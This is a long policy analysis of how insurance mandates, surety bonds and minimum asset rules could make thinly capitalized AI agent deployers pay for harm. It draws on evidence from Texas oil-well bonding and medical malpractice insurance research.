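*When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that some insurers now ask for more evidence, including records of bias tests and of how people oversee a system. The article's main interviewee, a lawyer at Reed Smith, warns that an insurer can later use these disclosures to deny a claim. That risk gives a deployer with assets to protect a reason to answer honestly. A deployer with almost no assets loses little if the insurer denies a claim, but the victim goes unpaid. Compulsory insurance would therefore need to limit when insurers can refuse to pay victims.

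Outside testing is harder to fake than a questionnaire. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC launched its insurance together with a safety standard for agents, AIUC-1, and audits against that standard. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that another start-up, Harbor, plans to go further by monitoring every agent a customer runs, blocking bad decisions before they take effect and insuring the remaining risk. Neither report contains evidence that customers had fewer accidents.

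Agents may eventually be easier to observe than drivers were when the car insurance studies were done, because they act through software that can record everything they do. An insurer could even see from a log that an employee approved 100 payments in a minute and so can't have read them. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* proposes monitoring AI legal advice continuously in this way and basing premiums on measured performance. Once an insurer had built the software, monitoring each customer could cost little, which would make it practical to inspect businesses that pay only a few thousand dollars a year in premiums.

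Allen also proposes that governments license independent organizations to verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which funded Allen's research, developed this idea. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favorable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that verifiers would need a public license and that insurers relying on their work would still have their own money at risk. The second point is stronger, but it applies only if the verified company buys insurance.

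### Mandates and related bills

No American state appears to require general liability insurance for deploying AI agents. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of state legislation lists four AI laws enacted by August 3, and none of their titles suggests an insurance requirement. The list is incomplete, since it omits a Connecticut law signed in June.

That Connecticut law allows the state to license up to five verification organizations in a pilot program starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and courts would give a successful verification some weight as evidence. Ohio is considering a stronger version, under which verified companies would be presumed not liable for the risks the verifier checked. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hid a risk. A California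 bill would give certified systems a safe harbor from liability. These incentives are weakest for judgment-proof deployers, which have little liability to escape. Ohio's rule could also reduce demand for insurance, because verified companies would expect fewer successful claims.

Europe came closer to requiring deployers to carry insurance. In 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other losses. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, and withdrew the proposal in 2025. China has instead tried to increase the supply of insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines encouraging insurers to develop products for AI and other priority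 technologies, backed by a system of risk reserves.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supports compulsory insurance for AI companies, modeled on that for nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes but exempt deployers. Allen doesn't recommend a mandate and mainly worries that a lack of insurance will slow AI adoption.

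*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* notes another possible drawback. When an insurer is available to pay, victims and courts may act differently, as well as the insured company. This might lead to excessive litigation against wealthy defendants, but some extra litigation against judgment-proof deployers would be useful, since lawyers seldom find them worth suing.

### A broad or a narrow mandate

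In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout rejects a broad mandate that would require many AI developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Trout expects that several insurers would compete but spend little on studying the risk before selling. They would offer limited cover at first, wait for claims, and perhaps set premiums too low in order to gain customers. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives, which would do little to check their parent companies' behavior.

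The narrow mandate that Trout prefers would apply to catastrophes caused by a few leading developers. It would require coverage limits of $2 billion or more and forbid captive insurers. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few would cover several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but most would refuse to cover much more than $500 million. So the developers would have to form a jointly owned insurer, or the government would have to make existing insurers share the risk. In the later article, Trout treats a mandate as a fallback if the developers don't create such an insurer voluntarily.

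The narrow version would probably produce better insurers, but it wouldn't apply to a firm with $200,000 whose agent can destroy a stranger's records, because the accident is far too small to count as a catastrophe and the firm isn't a leading developer. The broad version would apply to that firm, but with a coverage limit 20 times the possible harm and a premium the firm almost certainly couldn't pay.

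An insurance mandate could depend on what an agent can do. California already requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or their own assets. A comparable rule could apply to businesses whose agents move other people's money or can alter other companies' systems, with the required coverage rising with the number of customers exposed. A bakery that only uses an agent to write its menus would not need a policy. Legislators would still have to define which kinds of access count, and insurers would have to offer coverage at a price that careful small firms could afford.

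## Bonds and minimum capital, tested on oil and gas drilling

California lets companies testing self-driving cars show that they can pay damages through insurance, a bond or their own assets. Oil and gas regulators have used bonds and asset tests for decades, because drillers often run out of money before sealing their old wells. Their records are evidence of what happens when a law makes thinly capitalized businesses put more money at risk.

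### Deposits, surety bonds and asset requirements

A cash deposit is money that a business hands over in advance and gets back once it has met its obligations. A surety bond is a guarantee from a third party, the surety, which charges a fee. If the business fails to do what the bond requires, the surety pays up to a fixed amount and may then recover the money from the business. A bond form from the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas there, binds the operator and the surety "jointly and severally," so the state can collect the full amount from either. A minimum asset requirement bars a business from an activity unless it owns at least a certain amount, but doesn't require it to set any money aside.

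| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who bears the loss in the end | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The business, from money already handed over | The business | Owners can't withdraw the money, so it stays at stake |
| Surety bond | The surety | The business, as far as it can repay; the surety bears the rest | The business's own assets stay at stake, and the fee can reward safeguards |
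| Minimum asset requirement | The business | The business, up to its assets; victims bear the rest | None on businesses that already qualify; the poorest stay out |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, apart from any deductible | Depends on whether the premium reflects safeguards |

The firm in the earlier example has $200,000, and its AI agent could cause $5 million in harm. A $100,000 deposit would not change its choice of safeguards, because it already stands to lose that money in an accident. The deposit would only stop the owners from withdrawing that money before an accident. A $2.5 million surety bond would lead the firm to choose full safeguards if the surety checked safeguards and charged the expected cost of claims, because the firm would then face the same costs as under a $2.5 million insurance requirement.

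Surety bonds and insurance differ more for a deployer with $3 million. A $5 million insurance policy could make that deployer careless. If it had a $5 million surety bond instead, it would have to repay the surety for any claim it paid, with everything the deployer owned if necessary, so it would choose full safeguards even if the surety never inspected them.

### How high a minimum should be

Shavell showed in 2005 that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm a business could cause.

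A $5 million minimum would exclude a deployer with $4.9 million, even though that deployer would choose full safeguards anyway and would pay for nearly all of the loss from an accident. It would wrongly use the agent only if the agent earned between $29,800 and $30,000 a year, and even then society would lose at most $200. But the minimum would stop it from running agents that earn $40,000 or $100,000, which are clearly worth having. Lowering the requirement slightly from $5 million therefore gains more than it loses.

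It is harder to decide whether to exclude poorer deployers. The firm with $200,000 runs its agent at a total cost to society of $51,000. Excluding the firm would save society $11,000 if the agent earned $40,000, but would waste $9,000 if it earned $60,000. The best minimum depends on how many deployers of each kind there are. In Shavell's model, some minimum is worthwhile whenever the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm with no care, which is $100,000 in this example.

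Shavell's minimum works only by keeping people out. Companies may respond differently, because their owners can add capital to qualify. Shavell notes that in a 1995 model by Rohan Pitchford, owners do this and their firms then take more care. Shavell's model also assumes that the state can observe assets. A company could pass an annual check and pay its money to shareholders the next day, which is a practical reason to prefer a deposit or a bond.

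Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed one assumption in Shavell's model, so that care makes accidents smaller, as backups do for an AI agent, rather than less likely. An injurer then takes either proper care or none. In the earlier backup example, the threshold for proper care is $1.5 million in assets.

Admitting deployers just below this threshold can do more harm than good, because each one skips backups and creates $50,000 in expected harm. Kim and Koh show that it may be best to exclude all of them. In the example, this is true if agents earning at least $15,000 earn less than $50,000 on average. The minimum would then be $1.5 million, which exceeds the $1 million of harm that a careful deployer would cause. A regulator that considered only careful businesses would set the minimum too low.

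According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, theory gives conflicting advice about whether asset or insurance requirements are better, depending on whether injurers control the probability of an accident or its size. But Kim and Koh agree with Shavell that letting people qualify through insurance is better if insurers can observe care. They disagree with Shavell most clearly about how strict a pure asset requirement should be.

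### The Texas bond rule of 2001

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to provide a bond or similar security. The state's bond form makes the bond conditional on plugging wells (sealing them permanently) and cleaning up pollution. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this law to measure how operators' ability to escape costs through bankruptcy had affected the industry.

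The law's timing created a natural experiment, because similar firms came under the new rule at different times for reasons unrelated to their behavior. Texas operators renew their licenses every year, in a month that the Railroad Commission assigns. The bond rule applied from each firm's first renewal after the start of March 2002, so a firm with a March renewal needed a bond almost a year before one with a February renewal. Boomhower could compare the output of firms with and without bonds in the same month, when both faced the same oil prices. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports no significant differences in output or number of leases between firms with different renewal months.

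Many small firms left the industry. The table shows the share of firms that left in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it was phased in. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001–02 | Left in 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

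In Boomhower's main estimates, the overall increase is about 5 to 7 percentage points, on top of a normal rate of roughly 10%. A comparison with neighboring Louisiana, which did not change its rule at that time, gives an increase of 7.5 points. A fall in oil prices or another national shock is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

The smallest 80% of firms also produced about 5% less oil and gas once they needed a bond. License renewals in the three years before and after the phase-in had no measurable effect on output. Much of the lost production moved to other firms. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed operator during the phase-in, compared with 9% in nearby years. For their most productive leases, the share was 12.8%, compared with 3.9%. Boomhower concludes that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and that firms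 stopped some expensive production that may have cost society more than it was worth.

Before the rule, small firms that left the industry abandoned about nine unplugged wells per 100 leases they operated, compared with about three afterward. Large firms abandoned fewer than two before the rule, and their rate didn't change measurably. The total number of wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3, partly because fewer firms left after the phase-in.

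The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of rules on water protection and well plugging fell by about a third among the smallest 80% of firms, but did not change meaningfully among large firms. The fall began around the time the law requiring bonds passed, before any firm needed one. One possible reason is that sureties base their prices partly on a firm's safety record, so operators had an incentive to improve it early. The firms with the worst records also tended to leave, so the improvement came from their departure as well as from greater care among those that stayed.

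Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. This result is more relevant to AI than the one on unplugged wells because blowouts are accidents, not neglected chores. The evidence is weaker, though, because half of the blowout records lack the permit number that would reliably identify the operator, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals. Comparing Texas with Louisiana reduces the estimated fall to 51%.

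The rule prevented harm much larger than the cost of plugging. Boomhower estimates the damage from an abandoned well at about $120,000, of which $109,000 comes from the risk to groundwater and less than $9,000 from the state's eventual cost of plugging it. These figures depend on strong assumptions, especially about how often wells leak. But they show how a bond can be useful even when it is much smaller than the harm. If an operator can prevent $120,000 of damage by doing a $15,000 job, a $15,000 bond is enough to make the job worth doing.

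### Wells that end up with weaker owners

A company can also avoid plugging a well by selling it to someone unlikely to pay for the work. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. NBER's summary of their research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that about 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, excluding several large mergers, or one sale every 13 years for the average well.

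Wells with little expected revenue sold more often and usually went to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that were no longer producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar unsold wells. The gap was wider for small buyers. Compared with wells that stayed with a large firm, wells sold by a large firm to a small one were about 9 points less likely to be plugged, and wells sold by one small firm to another were about 13 points less likely.

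These sales may have an innocent explanation. A small company with low overheads may be able to profit from a well that a large one would close, and the wells sold were more likely to remain in production. Their total production after the sale was about the same as that of other wells, so any benefit from specialization probably came from lower costs rather than more oil. Armitage and colleagues controlled for each well's age, depth and past output, among other things. But in Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?*, Armitage acknowledges that the analysis does not perfectly isolate the effect of a sale. Sellers may know about problems that don't appear in the data.

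Ringleb and Wiggins looked for a similar pattern in the creation of companies. They studied hazards that take years to cause harm, such as workplace exposures that lead to disease, because a small firm that does the dangerous work may no longer exist by the time people fall ill. They estimated that avoiding liability had produced about 20% more small corporations, based on a statistical analysis of small-firm entry across industries. The analysis doesn't show why anyone founded a particular company, and many other things changed over those years.

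Later evidence on pollution supports only part of their argument. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic releases across American states as they adopted strict liability for polluters. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, but its effect depended on firm size. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but their number had not necessarily grown. The Texas results are more direct evidence that escaping liability keeps some small firms in business, since many closed when they could no longer escape it cheaply. But some careful firms may have left because they couldn't raise the money for a bond.

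AI deployers could easily copy the sale of old wells. A software company with an unreliable agent could sell it, along with its customer contracts, to a two-person firm that would collect subscriptions until something went wrong. Several states are considering whether to require larger bonds when a well changes hands. Armitage thinks this could discourage sales meant to avoid liability while still allowing those that lower costs. Small buyers would pay more for a bond, which is appropriate if they are more likely to go bankrupt. The higher price is a drawback only if sureties can't tell careful small firms from careless ones and therefore overcharge the careful ones.

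### How far bonds fall short

Most oil and gas bonds are tiny compared with the cost of the work they are supposed to guarantee. The news organizations ProPublica and Capital & Main found that 15 states producing nearly all American oil and gas held $2.7 billion in bonds against $151.3 billion in expected cleanup costs, or less than 2%. The cleanup figure assumes that the states would have to clean up every well. It overstates the likely bill to taxpayers because many companies will plug their own wells, but the comparison is still a fair measure of how little the companies have at stake. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost of plugging a well, based on what the states had actually spent.

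Some of the rules require very little. Oklahoma exempts companies from posting a bond if they can show they are worth $50,000, which is in effect a minimum asset requirement. Kansas lets companies without recent violations pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and seven out of eight do. The state holds less than $13 for each unplugged well.

Texas relies heavily on blanket bonds, which cover all of an operator's wells. In testimony on a state bill, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said that a $25,000 bond covered up to ten wells and that some operators had bonded more than 100 wells for $250,000. It put the average cost of plugging a well at $23,000. At that average, $25,000 would pay about 11% of the cost of plugging ten wells, and $250,000 would pay the same share for 100 wells but less than 3% for 400.

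A $25,000 bond was a serious commitment for the smallest operators, since a fifth of Texas operators had annual revenue below about $27,000 in the years before the rule. It is a much smaller burden for a company with hundreds of wells, which may be one reason the 2001 rule, though successful, did not solve the problem. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that the state has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, meaning unplugged wells with no solvent operator that the state can find. Part of the increase may come from better counting, since federal cleanup money gave states a reason to document old wells. In 2025, Texas legislators passed a bill to make companies take more responsibility for inactive wells before they become orphans, according to Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025).

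Federal minimum bonds are higher, at $150,000 for an operator's wells on one lease or $500,000 for all its wells in a state, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). Raimi and Cilento (2026, *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*) found that decommissioning cost about $67,000 per site on average, so the statewide bond would pay for about seven sites.

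A regulator that waits until a company is in trouble to ask for a larger bond may not be able to collect it. Remnant, an oil company in New Mexico, bought several hundred aging wells, cut its maintenance staff and filed for bankruptcy within four years of arriving. According to ProPublica, Remnant and a related company had posted $1.5 million in bonds for wells that could cost the state $67 million to clean up. When the state asked for about $3 million more, the companies provided less than a tenth of that and kept pumping. The wells had earned roughly $2 billion over their lives, mostly for earlier owners, so the industry could easily have paid for the cleanup if the state had collected the money while production was high.

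### Why accidents are harder to bond than plugging costs

Every well eventually needs plugging, and a regulator can estimate the cost beforehand. *Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi, Krupnick and colleagues, 2021) uses data from up to 19,500 wells to estimate typical costs and what drives them. Costs vary widely. Of the roughly 2,150 sites that Raimi and Cilento studied, five cost $1,000 each and nine cost more than $1 million each. But much of the variation reflects things an inspector can find out, such as a well's depth and age, and the differences partly average out for an operator with many wells.

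A well's owner will almost certainly have to plug it, so setting the money aside wastes little. If tying up cash costs a company 5% a year, depositing the full $50,000 needed to plug a well costs $2,500 a year, and the owner gains nothing by walking away. A deposit covering the $5 million AI accident would cost $250,000 a year, even though the expected harm with full safeguards is only $10,000. The agent earns only $40,000, so no deployer would run it on those terms.

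A surety can avoid this waste by guaranteeing many businesses at once and holding enough money to cover the few that fail. But if the firm with $200,000 caused a $5 million accident, the surety could recover at most 4% of its payment. The bond would effectively be insurance, and the surety would have the same trouble as an insurer in pricing the agent's risk and checking its safeguards.

Without such cover, an oil company may not have enough money left to pay for a pollution accident. In Haynes Boone's *Norfleet in Inside Climate News* (2026), the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet says there is often little money left by the time a court considers environmental costs.

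### What a bond for AI agents would need

A regulator setting the size of the bond would have no figure as reliable as the cost of plugging a well. As with required insurance cover, it could start with what the agent can access and how many customers are exposed. A blanket bond for all of a deployer's agents would cover a smaller share of the risk as the business grew. Weber (2021), in *Bonding Requirements for Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania*, recommends abolishing blanket bonds and revising bond amounts every two years. Two years would be too long for AI agents, whose abilities and uses can change within months.

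The bond also has to be larger if failures are hard to prove. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical study of guarantees for expert services, expresses this as L ≥ v/θ, where L is the guarantee, v is the sum it has to outweigh and θ is the share of failures that someone can prove. If v is $300,000 and 60% of failures can be proved, the guarantee must be at least $500,000. The provable share falls when the tool that checks an agent's work runs on the same model as the agent, since both may make the same mistake. A guarantee is credible only up to the amount the guarantor could pay and courts would enforce, so if too few failures are provable, no credible guarantee is large enough. A surety could increase the amount available by adding its own money, but victims would still have to prove what happened.

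Someone must then decide when the bond pays out. An inspector can see whether a well is plugged, and a freight broker's bond pays out when the broker has not paid a trucking company. Whether an AI agent made a mistake is easier to dispute. Waiting for a court judgment would protect deployers from false claims but could take years. Automatic payment would be faster but would require reliable evidence.

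*RAILS* (2026) proposes a system for settling transactions between AI agents that accepts only evidence an identifiable party has vouched for. In tests where an unsigned note was the only sign of a defect, the system did not settle the transaction. Of two AI models that could read the notes, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the defect in all but one case, while GPT-5.5 approved half of the defective transactions. A strict standard of evidence prevents forged claims, but a supplier whose records have vanished may have no signed evidence, because the logs belong to the deployer. A bond rule could require deployers to keep tamper-proof logs, and could presume that the agent was at fault if the logs are missing.

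The rule must also cover harm that appears late. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but a client may not discover that an agent has been corrupting its accounts until the next audit, and stolen data may surface years later. By then the deployer may have changed sureties or closed. The offshore oil regulator BSEE has a bond form on which a new surety chooses whether to accept obligations that earlier sureties guaranteed, and on one such form the surety declined them. For AI agents, the simplest rule would be that whoever was the surety at the time of the mistake is responsible for it, and remains responsible for several years after the bond ends. Sureties would charge more for this, and regulators would have to hold deposits longer, which would be hardest on small firms.

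A modest bond would work best for covering the predictable costs of closing down. When a deployer goes out of business, someone needs to switch off its agents, cancel their passwords and return or delete customers' data. If nobody does this, an agent could keep running with access to customers' systems and no responsible owner, much like an orphan well. A regulator could estimate the cost of the work from the number of connected accounts and check whether it was done. Even a firm with $200,000 could probably afford the bond, although the bond would cover very little of a $5 million accident.

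## What medical malpractice shows about insured defendants

A bond or an insurance policy makes a fixed sum available to victims, but a serious accident can do far more harm than that sum covers. Almost all practicing American doctors carry malpractice insurance, so lawsuits against them show who pays for harm beyond the policy limit. Researchers have also studied malpractice to test whether liability makes people safer when an insurer can pay.

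### Policy limits become caps

Texas required insurers to report the large malpractice claims they paid, along with the policy limit and any jury verdict. *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments* (Zeiler, Silver and colleagues, 2007) used these reports to study 9,525 claims against doctors that closed between 1990 and 2003. In 98.5% of cases, the patient received no more than the limit of the doctor's main policy. About 16% of payments were within 5% of the limit, and most of those matched it exactly.

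Patients who won more than the limit at trial usually collected only part of it, as the results of 196 successful trials show.

| Jury verdict compared with policy limit | Cases | Average share of verdict paid | Cases in which the doctor paid personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 105 | 85% | 2 |
| 1 to 2 times the limit | 36 | 72% | 2 |
| 2 to 3 times | 13 | 52% | 1 |
| 3 to 4 times | 5 | 30% | 1 |
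| 4 to 5 times | 6 | 34% | 2 |
| More than 5 times | 31 | 24% | 1 |

*Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (Silver, Hyman and colleagues, 2015) extended the data to 12,383 claims from 1988 to 2005. Apart from deductibles, doctors paid out of pocket in only 77 cases, about four a year in a state with around 28,000 practicing doctors. More than half of these payments were $100,000 or less.

Patients' lawyers have good reasons not to pursue a doctor's savings. Suppose an insurer offers its full $500,000 limit and the doctor has another $250,000 that a court could seize. To pursue the full $750,000, the patient must turn down the offer, wait for a trial and risk getting nothing. Silver and colleagues calculate that going to trial is worthwhile on average only if the chance of winning exceeds 67%, even before counting the cost of the trial.

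Texas protects homes from creditors unusually well, so doctors in some other states may pay personally more often. *Everything's Bigger in Texas* (Baker, Helland and Klick, 2015) also describes an informal norm among plaintiffs of sparing a doctor's personal assets unless the doctor is grossly underinsured. This norm would discourage doctors from buying very small policies. The trial results give little support for it, since only one doctor paid personally in the 31 cases where the verdict was more than five times the policy limit.

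The average limit on doctors' malpractice cover, adjusted for inflation, fell by 58% between 1986 and 2003 for most claims, and by 68% for claims over injuries to newborns. Doctors facing newborn claims, which tend to be the largest, were also less likely than others to have $1 million in cover. Silver and colleagues think high prices are the most likely reason. But a small policy can also protect a doctor from being sued at all. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the researchers that they routinely reject cases when the limit is too low.

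An AI deployer could benefit from a small policy in the same way. Suppose the firm with $200,000 in assets buys a $1 million policy, and its agent then causes $5 million in harm. The victims would risk $1 million to gain another $200,000 if they held out for the firm's assets as well, which makes sense only if their chance of winning is above 83%. If they take the insurer's money instead, the firm keeps its $200,000. Unless its premium depended on its safeguards, the firm would have less financial reason to be careful than if it were uninsured.

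### The duty to settle

Insurers usually decide whether to settle a lawsuit, which creates a conflict of interest with the customer they are defending. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of winning $2 million and offers to settle for the doctor's $500,000 policy limit. If the insurer could never owe more than the limit, it would expect to pay only $250,000 plus legal costs by going to trial, but the doctor would owe the other $1.5 million if the patient won.

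Nearly every American state therefore requires insurers to accept reasonable settlement offers. In Texas, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, the duty applies when the policy covers the claim, the patient asks for no more than the policy limit and offers to release the doctor from all claims, and a prudent insurer would accept given the risk of a larger verdict. An insurer that wrongly refuses may have to pay the entire verdict. In the example, the insurer's expected cost of going to trial would rise to $1 million, so it would settle.

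According to *Settlement at Policy Limits and the Duty to Settle* (Hyman, Black and Silver, 2011), the duty to settle encourages patients to offer to settle at the policy limit, and insurers to accept, when expected damages exceed that limit. This helps explain why so many payments match the limit exactly. A similar duty for insurers of AI agents would get victims paid sooner, but victims would usually accept the policy limit and release the deployer from everything else it owed.

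### Practicing without insurance

Silver and colleagues studied only insured doctors, so their data can't show what patients recover from uninsured ones. Florida allows doctors to practice without insurance under certain conditions. A doctor there must ordinarily have at least $100,000 available per claim, or $250,000 with hospital privileges, through insurance, an escrow account or a bank's letter of credit. A doctor can instead agree to pay malpractice judgments up to the same amount within 60 days and tell patients that he or she is uninsured, for example with a sign in the reception area. The state can suspend the license of a doctor who doesn't pay.

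For most doctors, a medical license is worth much more than $250,000, so the threat of losing it makes the promise to pay fairly credible without tying up any money. Patients can also see the sign and go elsewhere. But the law does little for a patient whose injuries cost $5 million, because the doctor can keep the license after paying $250,000.

Neither the license nor the sign would work as well for AI deployers. Deployers generally need no license to run an agent, and an owner whose company fails to pay can start another. A regulator could bar such owners from deploying agents in a new business until they had paid a minimum amount. A warning to customers would not protect a stranger whose records the agent might delete.

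### Does malpractice liability make care safer?

A doctor who never pays damages might still practice carefully to avoid higher premiums, a damaged reputation or the strain of a lawsuit. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) tested the effect of liability by studying military patients who could not sue. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied states that capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies released since 1990, including earlier versions of these two.

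| Source | Comparison | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Frakes and Gruber | US military patients with and without the right to sue, 2003–13 | 5% lower inpatient spending without liability, and no measurable harm to patients |
| Zabinski and Black | Hospitals in five states that adopted caps in 2003–05 and hospitals in other states | More preventable injuries after caps |
| Mello and colleagues | 37 studies of places, doctors or institutions with different liability risks | No sign that liability helped in 15 of 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 9 of 16 studies of childbirth care, or any of 7 studies of avoidable admissions and readmissions |

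During the period Frakes and Gruber studied, active-duty service members treated at military hospitals could not sue for malpractice, but retirees and family members could. All of them could sue over treatment at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared the two groups' care in both settings and also examined hospital closures that moved active-duty patients to civilian hospitals. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the data covered nearly 12 million people and that patients who couldn't sue received 22% less diagnostic testing.

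Liability therefore changed what doctors did, apparently without making patients healthier. However, military patients are younger and fitter than most, and many of their doctors are salaried. Families who sue over care at a military hospital bring their claims against the government, so the study provides little evidence about doctors whose own money is at risk.

Zabinski and Black measured injuries that good hospital care can often prevent, such as accidental punctures during surgery. According to Mello and colleagues, a 2018 version of the study found that caps on malpractice damages increased the share of patients with any such injury by 0.16 percentage points. In Medical Xpress (2022), the health researcher Jack Needleman says the most detailed research on caps estimated a 16% increase in preventable adverse events. Relias Media reports that injuries increased but deaths did not.

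Mello and colleagues describe this study as an outlier whose only obvious flaw is its narrow focus on one kind of cap. But only five states changed their laws, so an unrelated problem at a few hospitals in those states could have distorted the result.

The latest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), reaches a conclusion similar to that of Mello and colleagues. It finds that caps on pain-and-suffering damages generally did not worsen patients' outcomes, although a few studies found more birth complications or more deaths from medical errors and complications. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals have an interest in limiting malpractice damages.

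### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Most patients who die in a hospital die of their illness, so even a large change in deaths caused by carelessness could be hard to detect in total mortality. Accidental punctures are a more direct measure of care. Zabinski and Black's results fit this explanation. In their 2018 version, 4 of the 18 tests of deaths showed a significant effect, compared with 62 of 93 tests of nonfatal injuries outside childbirth.

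Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove there isn't one. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that many estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a useful effect from none. Dangerous hospitals attract more lawsuits, which can hide any improvement that lawsuits cause. Sage and Underhill argue in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020) that Mello and colleagues may have missed an effect by combining minor legal reforms with very different measures of risk, such as premiums.

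Almost all of the studies compare more liability with less, rather than with none, and doctors may not notice the difference between more and less. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review* reports that 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practiced defensive medicine, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest. If doctors everywhere fear lawsuits about equally, comparing states will reveal little about the effects of that fear.

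Less liability can help some patients while harming others. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?* examined surgery for a type of shoulder fracture. In states with less liability pressure, additional surgery was associated with more successful treatments but also more deaths, possibly because surgeons operated on frailer patients.

The standard of care required of doctors may affect quality more than the amount they could owe in damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no decline in quality after damages were capped, but some improvement when states raised the standard of care that courts expected. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement occurred in areas where care had been worse. This supports specifying the safeguards expected of AI deployers, such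 as tested backups, instead of relying on higher damages to make a vague duty of care effective.

The evidence suggests that changing the amount of malpractice liability has little effect on deaths, although liability may prevent some injuries. The evidence does not show what would happen if doctors had no liability, insurance or professional discipline.

### Premiums and past claims

Insurance pricing could explain part of the weak effect. Mello and colleagues note that a malpractice claim, unlike a car accident, doesn't ordinarily raise the premium of the person responsible. This may be because large claims are rare. Texas had about 690 large paid claims a year among 28,000 doctors, or an average of one per doctor roughly every 40 years. An insurer can therefore learn little about a doctor's care from a clean five-year record, and the same would be true for a small AI deployer.

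Silver and colleagues describe evidence that insurers differentiate among doctors more than this suggests. One Florida insurer's surcharges ranged from 50% to 500% of the standard premium, depending on a doctor's claims over seven years. Doctors whom ordinary insurers reject can get coverage from specialist insurers, which may charge up to five times as much. Many insurers also offer training or discounts for following safety guidelines.

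Better pricing would probably help but wouldn't solve the whole problem. Most negligent injuries never lead to a claim, and many claims involve no clear negligence, so even premiums based closely on past claims would often be too high for careful doctors and too low for negligent ones. Some errors are also momentary lapses that financial incentives can't easily prevent.

Institutions offer a partial test of the pricing explanation, because their premiums usually depend more on their own claims. Yet one study in Mello and colleagues' review found no link between nursing homes' recent claims and any of nine quality measures. Claims may not have improved care, or worse homes may have attracted more claims, which would have obscured any improvement.

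### Learning from claims in anesthesiology

Anesthesiology is the standard example of a profession using malpractice claims to improve safety. In 1985, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting insurers' files on closed claims. Caplan and colleagues reported in 1990 that about a third of the 1,541 claims they examined involved breathing problems, and 85% of those ended in death or brain damage. Reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented most of them.

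In 1986, the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted monitoring standards. Hospitals increasingly used pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, and carbon dioxide monitors, which can show that a breathing tube is misplaced. Over the following decades, serious accidents became rarer and anesthesiologists' malpractice premiums fell.

It is less clear that the claims project or the monitors caused the improvement. Harvard's hospitals had introduced monitoring standards before the project published its main findings, and drugs, equipment and training were improving at the same time. In a Danish trial of about 20,000 patients, published in 1993, pulse oximeters detected many more cases of low oxygen but did not significantly reduce deaths or overall complications, although such a trial could easily miss a reduction in very rare deaths. Cheney and colleagues concluded in 2006 that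 the long decline in the share of claims involving death or brain damage did not appear to result specifically from the new monitors.

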